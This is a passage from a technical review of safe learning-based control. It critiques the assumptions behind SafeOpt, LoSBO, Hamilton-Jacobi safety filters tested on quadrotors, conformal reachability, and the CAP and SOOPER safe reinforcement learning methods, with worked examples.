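This test counted misses above the band as well as below it, and misses at settings that SafeOpt might never try. Another test measured actual safety violations by running SafeOpt itself on 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials for each function. The table gives the share of runs that never got started, the share with a safety violation, and the final score. A final score of 100% means the algorithm found the best setting, and 0% means a setting right at the threshold.

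| Choice of β | Never started | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

All four versions had a valid Lipschitz constant, so the violations came from β. On average they were much rarer than the failures of containment, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different data. Even when B was a quarter of its true value, more than 99% of the runs were safe, because the formula for β is designed for the worst function with a given norm and most functions are easier. But an engineer has only one machine, and if it behaves like the worst function in the table, a run with β =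 2 has more than a one in four chance of an unsafe trial.

The table also suggests why engineers choose low values. With the correct bound, almost a third of the runs never started. An engineer notices at once when the algorithm is stuck and can reduce β until it proceeds, but gets no comparable signal when β is too small. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked on real machines with guessed constants. They conclude that in practice it is cautious but does not guarantee that every trial is safe.

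An overestimate of B would at least be safe, but they argue that engineers can't tell what counts as an overestimate. Mathematicians have described the norm in many ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but none of these descriptions shows how to turn what an engineer knows about a machine into a number for B. The bound also assumes that the kernel suits the function, and they found safety violations when the kernel's width was four times too large.

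### A limit on the slope instead

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes β from the safety check. It accepts a setting at distance d from a tested one if

y − E − L·d ≥ h

where y is the measured score, E is a bound on the noise and L is a Lipschitz constant for the score. The true score at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to the new setting, so the new setting is safe. The proof needs no kernel and no norm, and holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process still chooses among the accepted settings, so engineers can adjust β to speed up the search without affecting safety.

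In the numerical example, the true function's steepest slope is about 4.1. With L = 4.2 and no noise, LoSBO accepts settings up to d = 0.24, where the score is still just above zero, so it excludes the unsafe setting at 0.286. With L = 3, it would accept settings up to d = 0.33, including the unsafe one.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final score of 90.9%. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. The proof already rules out violations when L is valid, so the experiment shows that LoSBO searches well but does not test what happens when engineers have to guess L. Fiedler and colleagues have also not proved that LoSBO always explores properly, and they suspect that it does not for some unusual functions.

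The advantage of L is that engineers can relate it to what they know about the machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that L could come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. But in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that L and the noise bound are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm.

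### Estimating the norm from measurements

Setting B to the norm of the smoothest function that fits the measurements can only underestimate the true norm. In the example, which has a single measurement, this function has a norm of 1, while the true norm is 4.12.

More safe measurements do not remove the problem. Suppose the smoothest function through any number of noise-free measurements has norm b. For an untested setting with mean μ and width σ, there is always another function that fits every measurement equally well and has a score of v at that setting. Its norm is

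√( b² + ((μ − v)/σ)² )

The score v can be arbitrarily far below the threshold. This function fits all the measurements, so they cannot rule it out. Ruling it out requires an assumption that its norm is too large, and any method that estimates B from data needs such an assumption.

Tokmak and colleagues assume that the machine's behaviour resembles randomly generated functions. In each round, their algorithm constructs 1,000 functions that fit the measurements to within the noise and otherwise consist of bumps with random centres and heights. It calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can only make B larger. For the settings in their experiments, they prove that B has at least a 90% probability of being high enough, with 99% confidence.

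The proof requires the norms of the true function and the random functions to be independent draws from the same probability distribution. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to a prior assumption about a function that is fixed. In its test, B was too low for only 2 of 200 functions, well within the guarantee. But those 200 functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test came close to satisfying the assumption by design. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial, which is encouraging but covers only one machine.

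*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) measures the function on finer and finer grids and records the norm of the smoothest fit on each grid. These norms rise towards the function's true norm. For certain kernels, if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory describes how the remaining gap shrinks, so one can fit a curve to the recorded norms and extrapolate to estimate the true norm.

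For test functions of one variable, with up to 513 measurements, the estimates were very close to the true norms. The tests on functions of two variables used up to 6,561 measurements, but those estimates could not be checked because the true norms were not known. Wenzel and colleagues say that their second algorithm always gives an upper bound, but in their printed results it estimates 4.49873 for a sine wave whose true norm is 4.49880. The difference has no practical importance, but it shows that the algorithm does not guarantee an upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues describe the algorithms as partly heuristic when the number of measurements is finite.

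The method also needs noise-free measurements from the whole range of settings, and taking them must be safe. This is possible in the paper's main application, where a fast approximation replaces a slow controller for a chemical reactor, because a computer can calculate the slow controller's output for any state without running the reactor. An engineer tuning a physical machine would have to test unsafe settings to get these measurements.

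Safe measurements sometimes do reveal that the confidence bands are too narrow. In the numerical example, a trial halfway to the unsafe setting would have been safe, but with a score of 0.42 instead of the 0.99 that the Gaussian process predicted. With that measurement added, the smoothest function through both measurements has a norm of 4.10, close to the true 4.12, and the check would reject the unsafe setting even with β = 2. Small steps help here because the score starts to fall well before it reaches the threshold.

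Other machines give no such warning. Tokmak and colleagues expect irregular behaviour mainly in the unsafe region, and illustrate this with a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 50,000 steps, but with 1.0001 the distance grows about 148-fold. Trials at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would all end almost exactly at the target, so an engineer who estimated the norm from them would conclude that the function is almost flat.

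## A quadrotor whose safety bounds were exceeded by a fan

SafeOpt can pause between trials, but a drone in flight keeps moving while it gathers data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety filter built for this situation and tested on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. A learning algorithm controlled the drone's height in a room, and the filter had to keep the drone off the floor and ceiling. In one experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the drone's model did not include. The drone repeatedly hit the ground unless it also checked the model against its own measurements.

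Their theory still uses containment, but only at the edge of a safe set.

### A game against the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues split the dynamics into a known formula and an unknown *disturbance*, d(x), which covers every force that the formula leaves out. For the drone's vertical motion,

acceleration = k_T·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(x)

The state x is the drone's height and vertical speed, and u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The constants k_T and k₀ come from running the motors with the drone on a scale. The model's uncertainty is a range D̂(x) for the disturbance d(x), for example ±1.5 m/s². Containment here means that d(x) lies in D̂(x).

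*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game. At every moment the controller picks the thrust and an adversary picks a disturbance within D̂(x). The score is the drone's smallest distance to the floor or ceiling at any time, counted as negative if the drone goes through. The controller tries to maximize the score and the adversary tries to minimize it. The safety value V(x) is the score from state x if both play perfectly, and the safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more. A controller that can keep the drone safe against the worst disturbances in the range can also keep it safe against real wind within that range, which isn't adversarial.

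A computer finds V on a grid of states by working backwards from the end of the game. At each step, the value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the value a moment later if the controller uses the best thrust and the adversary the worst disturbance. This has the same form as SEE's risky Bellman equation, with the sign reversed and no γ. The calculation also yields a *safe policy*, which picks the thrust with the best worst-case effect on V. The filter lets the learning algorithm do anything while V is above zero, and applies the safe policy otherwise.

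Suppose, for illustration, that full thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 6 m/s² in still air. With a range of ±1.5 m/s², the adversary can reduce this to 4.5. A drone that falls at speed v then needs v²/9 metres to stop, so near the floor

V = h − v²/9

where h is the height. At 1.5 m and 3 m/s, V is 0.5, which means that the drone can still stop half a metre above the floor.

### Where the range has to be right

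The usual proof requires containment in every state, or at least in every state that obeys the constraints. Fisac and colleagues prove a result that asks for less:

> For any α ≥ 0, if d(x) lies in D̂(x) at every state where V(x) = α, then the safe policy keeps the system in the set of states where V(x) ≥ α.

The proof has three steps:

1. At a state where V = α, the safe policy can stop V from falling, whatever disturbance in D̂(x) the adversary picks. Otherwise the backward calculation would not have settled on α there.
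2. The drone moves continuously, so it cannot get from a V above α to a V below α without passing through a state where V = α.
3. The true disturbance at that state is in D̂(x), so if the safe policy acts there, V does not fall.

In the interior of the set, the model can be wrong by any amount, because an unexpected force there might carry the drone to the edge sooner but not across it. SEE's condition had to hold at every certified pair because its system moves in discrete steps and could jump over the edge. A real drone's computer works in steps too, so in practice the range also has to be right in a thin band around the edge.

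The edge depends on the drone's speed as well as its position. In the example, V = 0 both when the drone is hovering at floor level and when it is 1 m above the floor and falling at 3 m/s. A gust in the middle of the room could therefore matter for a fast drone but not for a slow one.

Being able to choose α is useful when the model is wrong in one region. Suppose a wind pushes the drone down at 3 m/s², twice what the range allows, but only below 0.4 m. A filter that applies the safe policy only at V = 0 might let the drone fall at 1.64 m/s at a height of 0.3 m. Under the model, full thrust would stop it just in time. With the actual wind, full thrust slows it by only 3 m/s², and it hits the floor at about 0.95 m/s. A filter that applies the safe policy at V = 0.4 uses the same wrong model but keeps the drone out of the wind, because all states where V = 0.4 are at 0.4 m or higher, where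 the range is correct.

Fisac and colleagues point out that the result does not specify a suitable α. The drone also has no advance information about where its model is wrong.

This is still a containment requirement, although it covers fewer states. Step 3 uses only the fact that V does not fall. An upward push of 3 m/s² is also outside the range, but near the floor it helps the drone stop. So, apart from technical complications where V has a kink, it would be enough for the worst predicted rate of change of V at the edge to be no higher than the true rate. This is the pessimism condition for a function whose higher values mean greater safety. Fisac and colleagues do not state this version as a theorem, but they come close in another proof, where they show that if the range holds at a state with probability q, the safe policy maintains or raises V there with probability at least q. They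 add that the probability will typically be higher, because some disturbances outside the range are not unfavourable.

### Checking the range during flight

To learn the range, the drone measures its acceleration, subtracts what the formula predicts, and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. D̂(x) is the 95% interval for the disturbance at each state. The 95% applies to each state separately, but the theorem assumes that the range holds along the whole edge. If the disturbances at 20 edge states were independent, the probability that the range held at all of them would be 36%. Nearby states have similar disturbances, so the actual probability is higher, but it can still be well below 95%.

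Computing a new V can take seconds or minutes, so the drone has to fly with a V based on older data. Meanwhile it updates the Gaussian process with each new measurement and calculates how likely the old range is to still be right. If this probability drops too low, the safe policy takes over before the drone reaches the edge.

Fisac and colleagues describe two such checks. The global check follows the theorem and calculates the probability that, for at least one α between 0 and the drone's current V, the range holds at every state where V = α. This requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 states at a time.

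The local check, which they used in the flights, considers only the drone's present state:

λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s)

Here d₋ and d₊ are the ends of the old range, m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation of the disturbance, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a range of ±2 m/s² and an s of 0.5 m/s², λ is almost 1 if the updated mean is 0, 0.84 if it is −1.5, and 0.16 if it is −2.5. When λ drops below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over and steers the drone towards states with a higher V, and so into a smaller safe set. The learning algorithm regains control when λ recovers.

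The local check does not examine the edge the drone is approaching, so it depends on the force changing gradually enough for measurements to show a problem while the drone still has room to stop. The proofs assume a limit on how fast d can change between neighbouring states, but a force that builds up within a few centimetres would leave little time to stop.

λ also measures containment, not pessimism. Near the floor it falls just as much for an unexpected upward push as for a downward one, and the drone retreats in both cases. Since the drone knows how V depends on speed, it could instead calculate the probability that V will not fall, which would avoid some unnecessary retreats.

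The safe policy is computed from the same model that has just proved unreliable. This is a minor problem for the drone because the thrust and the disturbance add together, so full thrust is the best response near the floor whatever the range of the disturbance. When the disturbance changes the effect of the controls, as it does for a car on ice, a wrong model could also recommend the wrong action.

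### Three experiments with real drones

The room limited the drone to heights between 0 and 2.8 m. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a separate onboard controller kept it level, so the safety calculation could treat it as a single point moving up and down.

In the first experiment, the learning algorithm started with all its parameters at zero and had to follow a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The range was fixed at ±1.5 m/s², with no online check. The drone began in mid-air and immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and the drone stopped just above the floor. The drone never crashed, but for a while the filter had to intervene repeatedly, which slowed the learning because the algorithm learned little when it was not in control. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed towards the target, and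 after about 60 seconds it was roughly following it.

In the second experiment, the drone learned the range itself. After 10 seconds of flight it fitted a new range and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. Ten seconds of data had made the range too narrow, so this set was too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the ends of the range, λ fell, and the safe policy repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A range based on the first 20 seconds gave a safe set between the previous two in size, and the interventions for low confidence stopped. As with SEE's deleted prediction, learning had removed some of the pessimism that protected the system, but here the online check compensated for the loss.

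For the fan experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter drone that was more sensitive to wind. They set the range to ±2 m/s², which was more than enough in calm air, and did not update it. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, which blew sideways and slightly upwards and affected the drone more strongly near the ground. The drone's other controllers had to work harder to keep it level and in position, and this disturbed its vertical motion. An engineer who assumed that the upward draught would push the drone away from the floor could easily have got the direction of the error wrong.

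Without the online check, the drone followed its target down into the draught and hit the ground several times. With the check, it detected the discrepancy near the floor and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, even when the target went down there again.

The theory did not strictly cover this test. It assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, but the fan made the disturbance at a given height and speed change from one moment to the next. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less.

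The paper describes the result as strong evidence that the local check is also effective in more general conditions. One flight with the check and one without are too few to support that claim. Even if the drone with the check had a 50% chance of hitting the ground, a single flight would still go well half the time. The flight without the check is more informative, because one crash is enough to show that a range with plenty of margin in calm air can fail when conditions change. The test was also easy in that the model had only two state variables, and the amount of computation needed to find V on a grid rises steeply with each additional one.

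### Faster updates of the safe set

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes a quadcopter that had to fly through a narrow passage with a fan blowing across it. The drone received wind readings as if it carried a flow sensor, and it updated its safety value function in flight instead of merely retreating. It got through in 9 out of 10 attempts, while a version that assumed still air consistently drifted into the obstacle. The paper suggests that uneven wind from the fan caused the one failure. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

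Other researchers prepare for changed conditions in advance. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains a single safety function that takes the road's friction and the size of the disturbance as inputs, so a car can use it in new conditions without recalculating it. A full-scale car driven close to its limits of grip stayed within its lateral boundaries in every session. Safety still depends on whether the estimates of friction and disturbance cover the real conditions.

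*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver fast enough to recompute the safe set on the robot itself. It leaves for future work a test in which the disturbance changes during the mission, as it did with the fan.

### Error bounds from past errors

The range in the quadrotor experiments came either from an engineer's judgement or from a Gaussian process. *Conformal prediction* avoids both by measuring how wrong a model was on fresh data and using those errors to set the width of its predictions. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply it to simulated carts, cars and drones in four steps:

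1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and fix the policy that will control the system.
2. Run the system and the network side by side in 1,000 new trials, and record how far apart they are after each step.
3. Choose an error radius for each step, so that a new true path has at least a 90% probability of staying within all the radii.
4. From 2,000 further starting states, draw a tube with these radii around the predicted path, and count the tubes that avoid every unsafe state.

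If a share p of the N tubes is clear, the probability that the system stays safe is at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where α = 0.1 is the permitted share of paths that leave their tubes, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 tubes are clear, the formula gives only 83%. Most of the shortfall comes from α, because the formula treats every path that leaves its tube as a failure. Many of these paths would be harmless, and in longer simulated runs the trained policies violated the constraints very rarely.

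The proof still requires containment, but only with a stated probability, and it needs no Lipschitz constant or RKHS norm. It does require new runs to come from the same distribution as the 1,000 calibration runs, with the same policy and surroundings. If someone switches on a fan after calibration, the 90% no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only a limited time. For a cart balancing a pole, Ma and colleagues could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Two competing methods did well on some drone tasks only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

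The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every starting state. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that standard conformal prediction gives only "marginal" coverage, an average over starting states. Paths from a few difficult states could therefore leave their tubes much more often. This changes the result little when nearly all tubes are clear. With average coverage, one can subtract α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, which lowers the best possible figure only from 82.9% to 82.6%.

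Conformal prediction can also provide a disturbance bound for a filter. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) does this for robot arms. If engineers know how fast the disturbance can change, the arm provably stays in its safe set. If they estimate this limit from a window of recent measurements, the arm stays there with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the measurements are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A sudden gust violates this condition. (Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the intervals as misses occur, is one response to this problem.)

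A safety value function learned by a neural network can also be wrong. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, point out that the learned value of a state may differ from the margin that the learned safe policy achieves from that state. They use conformal prediction to decide how early the filter should switch to that policy.

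### Learning the dynamics without leaving safety

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses a machine that has to learn its dynamics in a single continuous run, without restarting. The model is the set of all possible dynamics functions that lie within the Gaussian-process bands of every round so far.

The machine searches only among plans that obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under every function in the model. It picks one that would lead to a poorly understood state under at least one of those functions. If the true dynamics resemble that function, the machine reaches the state and collects useful data. Otherwise, the difference between the planned and actual paths is informative. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe at all times and finishes exploring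 after a limited number of rounds.

Safety follows from containment, as usual, and containment holds here with probability at least 1 − δ. The width of the bands depends on a known upper bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers found hard to supply for SafeOpt. The method predicts many steps ahead, and each prediction builds on the one before, so containment has to hold along the whole route and not only at the edge of a safe set.

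Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, drone and racing car. A computer cannot check a plan against infinitely many functions, so they drew a sample from the model, 50 functions for the pendulum and 15 for the drone and the car. In theory, a plan checked against a finite sample must keep an extra distance from the constraints. They left out this margin and instead adjusted the number of functions until the constraints held. They report no violations for the drone or the car.

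The 15 sampled functions that the computer checked almost certainly did not include the true dynamics, so these results need another explanation. To keep the drone within its limits, it was enough for at least one sampled path to come as close to a constraint as the true path did, or closer, wherever the true path came near one.

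## Adding a margin to predicted costs in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns a policy by trial and error from a reward received after each action. To make it learn safely, designers often add a second number, the *cost*, which measures harm. For example, a racing car might incur a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids. The machine must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit, C.

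A limit on average damage permits occasional accidents. If the limit C is 1, a policy that does damage of 10 in one run out of ten and none in the rest meets the limit. The safety filters discussed so far would reject this policy if their models predicted the accidents.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates a policy's total cost by simulating the policy in a learned model. To allow for the model's errors, the method, CAP, adds a penalty to the predicted cost of each step. The penalty is larger where the model is less certain. CAP uses a single estimate of the probability of each next state, rather than a set of predicted outcomes that could contain the true one, so safety depends on the size of the penalty.

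### How one-step errors add up

The next state is now random, so let p(x, u) be its true probability distribution and p̂(x, u) the model's estimate. V(x) is the expected total cost from state x when the machine follows the policy in the real world. A cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so distant costs matter less.

Suppose the machine follows the policy in the model for t steps and then in the real world for the rest of the run. If t is 0, the expected total cost is the true cost, J. As t increases, the expected total cost approaches the predicted cost, Ĵ.

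Going from t to t + 1 changes only one thing: the state that follows x_t and u_t now comes from the model instead of the real world. All earlier states come from the model in both cases, and all later transitions follow the real dynamics. The expected total cost therefore falls by γ^(t+1) · g(x_t, u_t), where

g(x, u) = average of V over p(x, u) − average of V over p̂(x, u)

Adding these differences for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on cancels all the intermediate totals. (Mathematicians call this telescoping.) What remains is

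J − Ĵ = expected sum over t of γ^(t+1) · g(x_t, u_t)

The states and actions in this sum come from following the policy in the model.

We add a penalty e(x, u) to each predicted cost. If e(x, u) is at least γ · g(x, u) at every pair the policy visits in the model, the penalised estimate is at least J. A policy that meets the limit with the penalty then also meets it in the real world.

Where the model predicts next states that are worse than the real ones, g is negative and no penalty is needed. These pessimistic errors can even offset optimistic errors elsewhere, because only the sum has to be large enough.

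This is a version of the pessimism condition for averages, with the true function V on both sides. Using the true function was not enough for a safety filter, because the filter could reach a state where no action passed its check. A fixed policy avoids this problem because it specifies an action for every state.

### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a wet floor and has a 2% chance of slipping at each step. A slip costs 10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the expected total cost is 1.53.

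In the model, the chance of slipping is 1%, which gives a predicted total cost of 0.83. Compared with the true probabilities, the model's probabilities shift one percentage point at each step from a state with a future cost of 10 to a state with a future cost of 1.53, so g is 0.01 × 8.47 = 0.085. The discounted number of steps before a slip in the model is 9.17. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.085 × 9.17 gives 0.70, which equals the gap between the predicted and true totals. If the limit is 1, the robot needs a penalty to reject this policy, because the predicted total is below the limit. A penalty of 0.076 per step is enough to raise the estimate to the true total of 1.53.

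If the model uses a 3% chance of slipping instead, it predicts a total of 2.13. Then g is −0.085, and the estimate is safe without any penalty.

### What CAP requires of the penalty

The designer does not know V, so Ma and colleagues use a stronger condition. Their penalty must cover the largest absolute difference between the true and modelled averages of any function in a class that includes V. For a system with finitely many states, they use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. The penalty is then γβ times an upper bound on this distance, where β is an upper bound on V.

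For the robot, the distance is 0.01 whether the model predicts 1% or 3%. With β = 10, the penalty is 0.09 per step in both cases:

| Modelled chance of a slip | Predicted cost | True cost | Penalty needed per step | Predicted cost with a penalty of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 1.53 | 0.076 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.13 | 1.53 | 0 | 2.83 |

In the first row, CAP's penalty is only slightly larger than necessary. In the second row, it raises a cost estimate that is already too high, and a robot with a cost limit of 2.5 would reject a policy whose true cost is only 1.53.

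Irrelevant errors can lead to a larger penalty. Suppose the model predicts the right chance of slipping but always places the robot one tile too far to the left, where the floor is just as wet. The predicted and true next states almost never match, so CAP's penalty is almost 9 per step, although g is zero.

To bound the distance from data, Ma and colleagues count how often the machine has tried each pair. For n trials, S states, A actions and K policies over the course of training, the bound is

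√( (S / 8n) · ln(4KSA / δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the penalised limit during training also meets the true one. The printed proof has some minor errors, but the result still holds if costs are never negative. For example, one line uses the model's value function for one of the two averages, although both should use the true V.

The bound is useful only with a lot of data. In the paper's smallest experiment, the machine moves on a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, and trains 30 policies on a total of 15,000 samples. If the samples were spread evenly and δ were 0.05, the bound at the end would be 1.35. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can be so conservative that no policy meets the limit. In practice, they replace it with κ/√n and choose κ separately. For the grid,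 the formula corresponds to a κ of about 10 before multiplying by γβ, while the fixed values they tested were 0.1 or less.

### Tuning the penalty during training

CAP adjusts κ after each round of training:

κ ← κ + α · (measured cost − C), but never below 0

The penalty rises when the policy's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, at a rate set by α. On the grid, a search sets the initial κ by starting at 10 and halving the value until some policy meets the penalised limit.

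The proof does not cover a tuned penalty. The tuning rule reduces κ whenever the machine's cost is below the limit, whether or not the model has improved, and stops adjusting it only when the cost equals the limit. It therefore removes any pessimism that isn't needed to stay within the limit, and removing too much becomes detectable only when the measured cost exceeds C.

For larger tasks, the measured cost comes from a single run, which makes rare accidents hard to detect. Suppose the limit is 1 and a policy causes damage of 10 in one run out of five. Its expected cost is 2, which is over the limit, but four runs out of five have zero cost, and κ falls after each of them. The rule moves κ in the right direction on average, but it raises κ only after an accident.

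The rule does have one advantage over a formula, because the measured cost reflects every error that affected the policy the machine used, including errors the uncertainty estimate missed.

### What CAP achieved in 2021

On the grid, each action had a 20% chance of moving the machine in a random direction, and the researchers drew rewards and costs at random for 100 different grids. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies in each run exceeded the cost limit. With κ fixed at 0.1, the average was 0.7. With the tuned κ, no policy exceeded the limit in any of the 100 runs, and the return (total reward) was 0.494, compared with 0.500 without a penalty.

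The count of zero violations is less conclusive than it looks. According to the paper, CAP estimates the cost from a single run only in the larger tasks, which suggests that the grid version used the exact expected cost. A real machine could not calculate that cost without knowing the dynamics. According to the appendix, the return in the first round may also be unusually high because the policy broke the limit. That is hard to reconcile with zero violations, unless the count leaves out the first round.

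The larger tasks were HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and Car-Racing, where the machine steers from images. For HalfCheetah, the cost is speed, and the limit of 152 is half the speed of an expert runner. For Car-Racing, any skid breaks the limit.

| κ | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: final cost | HalfCheetah: violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing: return | Car-Racing: violations in 200 episodes |
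|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Tuned | 1456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

For HalfCheetah, the tuned penalty gave a third more return than κ = 1 but led to about two violations. Two methods that learn without a model, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, reached similar returns but needed ten times as many steps and had 108 and 203 violations, respectively, in about 1,000 episodes. They had no violations in their first 100 episodes only because the robot had not yet learned to run.

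In Car-Racing, fixing κ at 1 led to far fewer violations than tuning it, but the car hardly learned to drive. The cost limit in this task is 0 and costs are never negative, so the tuning rule can never reduce κ. The tuned κ started at 0.1, a value that led to 149 violations when fixed, and had to increase from there.

The theorem covers neither of these tasks. For HalfCheetah, the penalty is the largest spread that any of five neural networks predicts for the next state. This measures the randomness each network predicts, not the error in its average prediction. Each plan also covers only 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so the machine must replan many times, and a bound for one fixed policy does not apply to the resulting behaviour.

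### Switching to a policy that is already safe

The filter in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which keeps a cautious policy in reserve, avoids having to predict the cost of a policy that is still learning. The algorithm, SOOPER, can get the cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. At step t, the filter compares the budget d with

Φ = cost so far + γ^t · Q(x, u)

Q is the predicted cost of taking action u and then following the cautious policy. It includes an uncertainty penalty at each step instead of a search for the worst model. If Φ reaches d, the cautious policy takes over. The rule as printed would allow control to pass back later, but the proof requires the switch to last until the end of the episode.

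Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9, and the machine has incurred a cost of 2 in three steps. If Q is 4, Φ is 2 + 0.9³ × 4 ≈ 4.9, which is within the budget, so the machine can take the action. If Q is 4.2, Φ is about 5.1 and the cautious policy takes over. A machine that has incurred little cost so far can therefore visit states that the cautious policy would avoid.

Besides containment, the proof assumes Gaussian noise of known size, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm, and a cautious policy that stays within the limit under every model compatible with the initial data.

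From these assumptions, it derives a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty, with

λ = C̄ · (γ / (1 − γ)) · (1 + √n_x) · β / σ_noise

C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum of the kernel, n_x is the number of state variables, and β is the width factor of the confidence bands. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 3 and noise of 0.1, λ is 8,910. An uncertainty of 0.001 adds 8.9 to the predicted cost of a step, although the true cost is at most 1. Less noise makes the penalty larger, because two narrow bell curves with slightly different centres overlap less than two wide ones.

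By the telescoping argument, the penalty only has to cover the signed differences along the cautious policy's simulated runs, whether or not containment holds. If the dynamics have no noise, the total cost can then exceed the budget by at most the amount that the last accepted estimate was too low.

### A gamble that the check allows repeatedly

With noise, the switching rule has a problem even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot can wait at no cost or try a shortcut that earns a reward. Each attempt has a 50% chance of damage costing 1.9 and a 50% chance of returning the robot to where it started. The budget is 1, the cautious policy always waits, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

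One attempt followed by the cautious policy has an expected cost of 0.95, so the check allows it. If the attempt causes damage, the cautious policy takes over. Otherwise, the robot has incurred no cost, and the check allows another attempt. A policy of repeated attempts will almost certainly damage the robot eventually, so its expected cost is 1.9, nearly twice the budget.

The proof averages over all possible next states as if the decision to switch did not depend on which one occurs, but the robot switches only after bad luck. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise rather than a coin toss, but Gaussian noise has almost the same effect when it decides which side of an edge the robot lands on. The theorem therefore seems to need another condition.

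A stricter filter could keep a running total of how much each accepted action raises the expected cost above that of the cautious policy. The first attempt would use up 0.95 of the budget whether or not it caused damage, and the filter would reject a second attempt. By another telescoping sum, the expected total cost is the cautious policy's cost plus the expected sum of these increases, so the filter would stay within the budget.

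### SOOPER in experiments

The experiments show no sign of this problem. In five simulated tasks, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* trained the cautious policy under one set of dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under another. SOOPER was the only one of four methods that stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and in each task it matched or beat the return of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images and when it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps.

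The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and always stayed within the cost limit.

The simulated costs are averages, usually over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. The tested version measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble of neural networks disagrees. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, the penalty disappears even though it is needed.

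### Taking the highest of several cost estimates

A machine can also learn the future cost directly. A *critic* is a neural network that estimates the total cost still to come for a given state and action. Suppose that at every step of a real run

Q(x_t, u_t) ≥ cost of this step + Q(x_{t+1}, u_{t+1})

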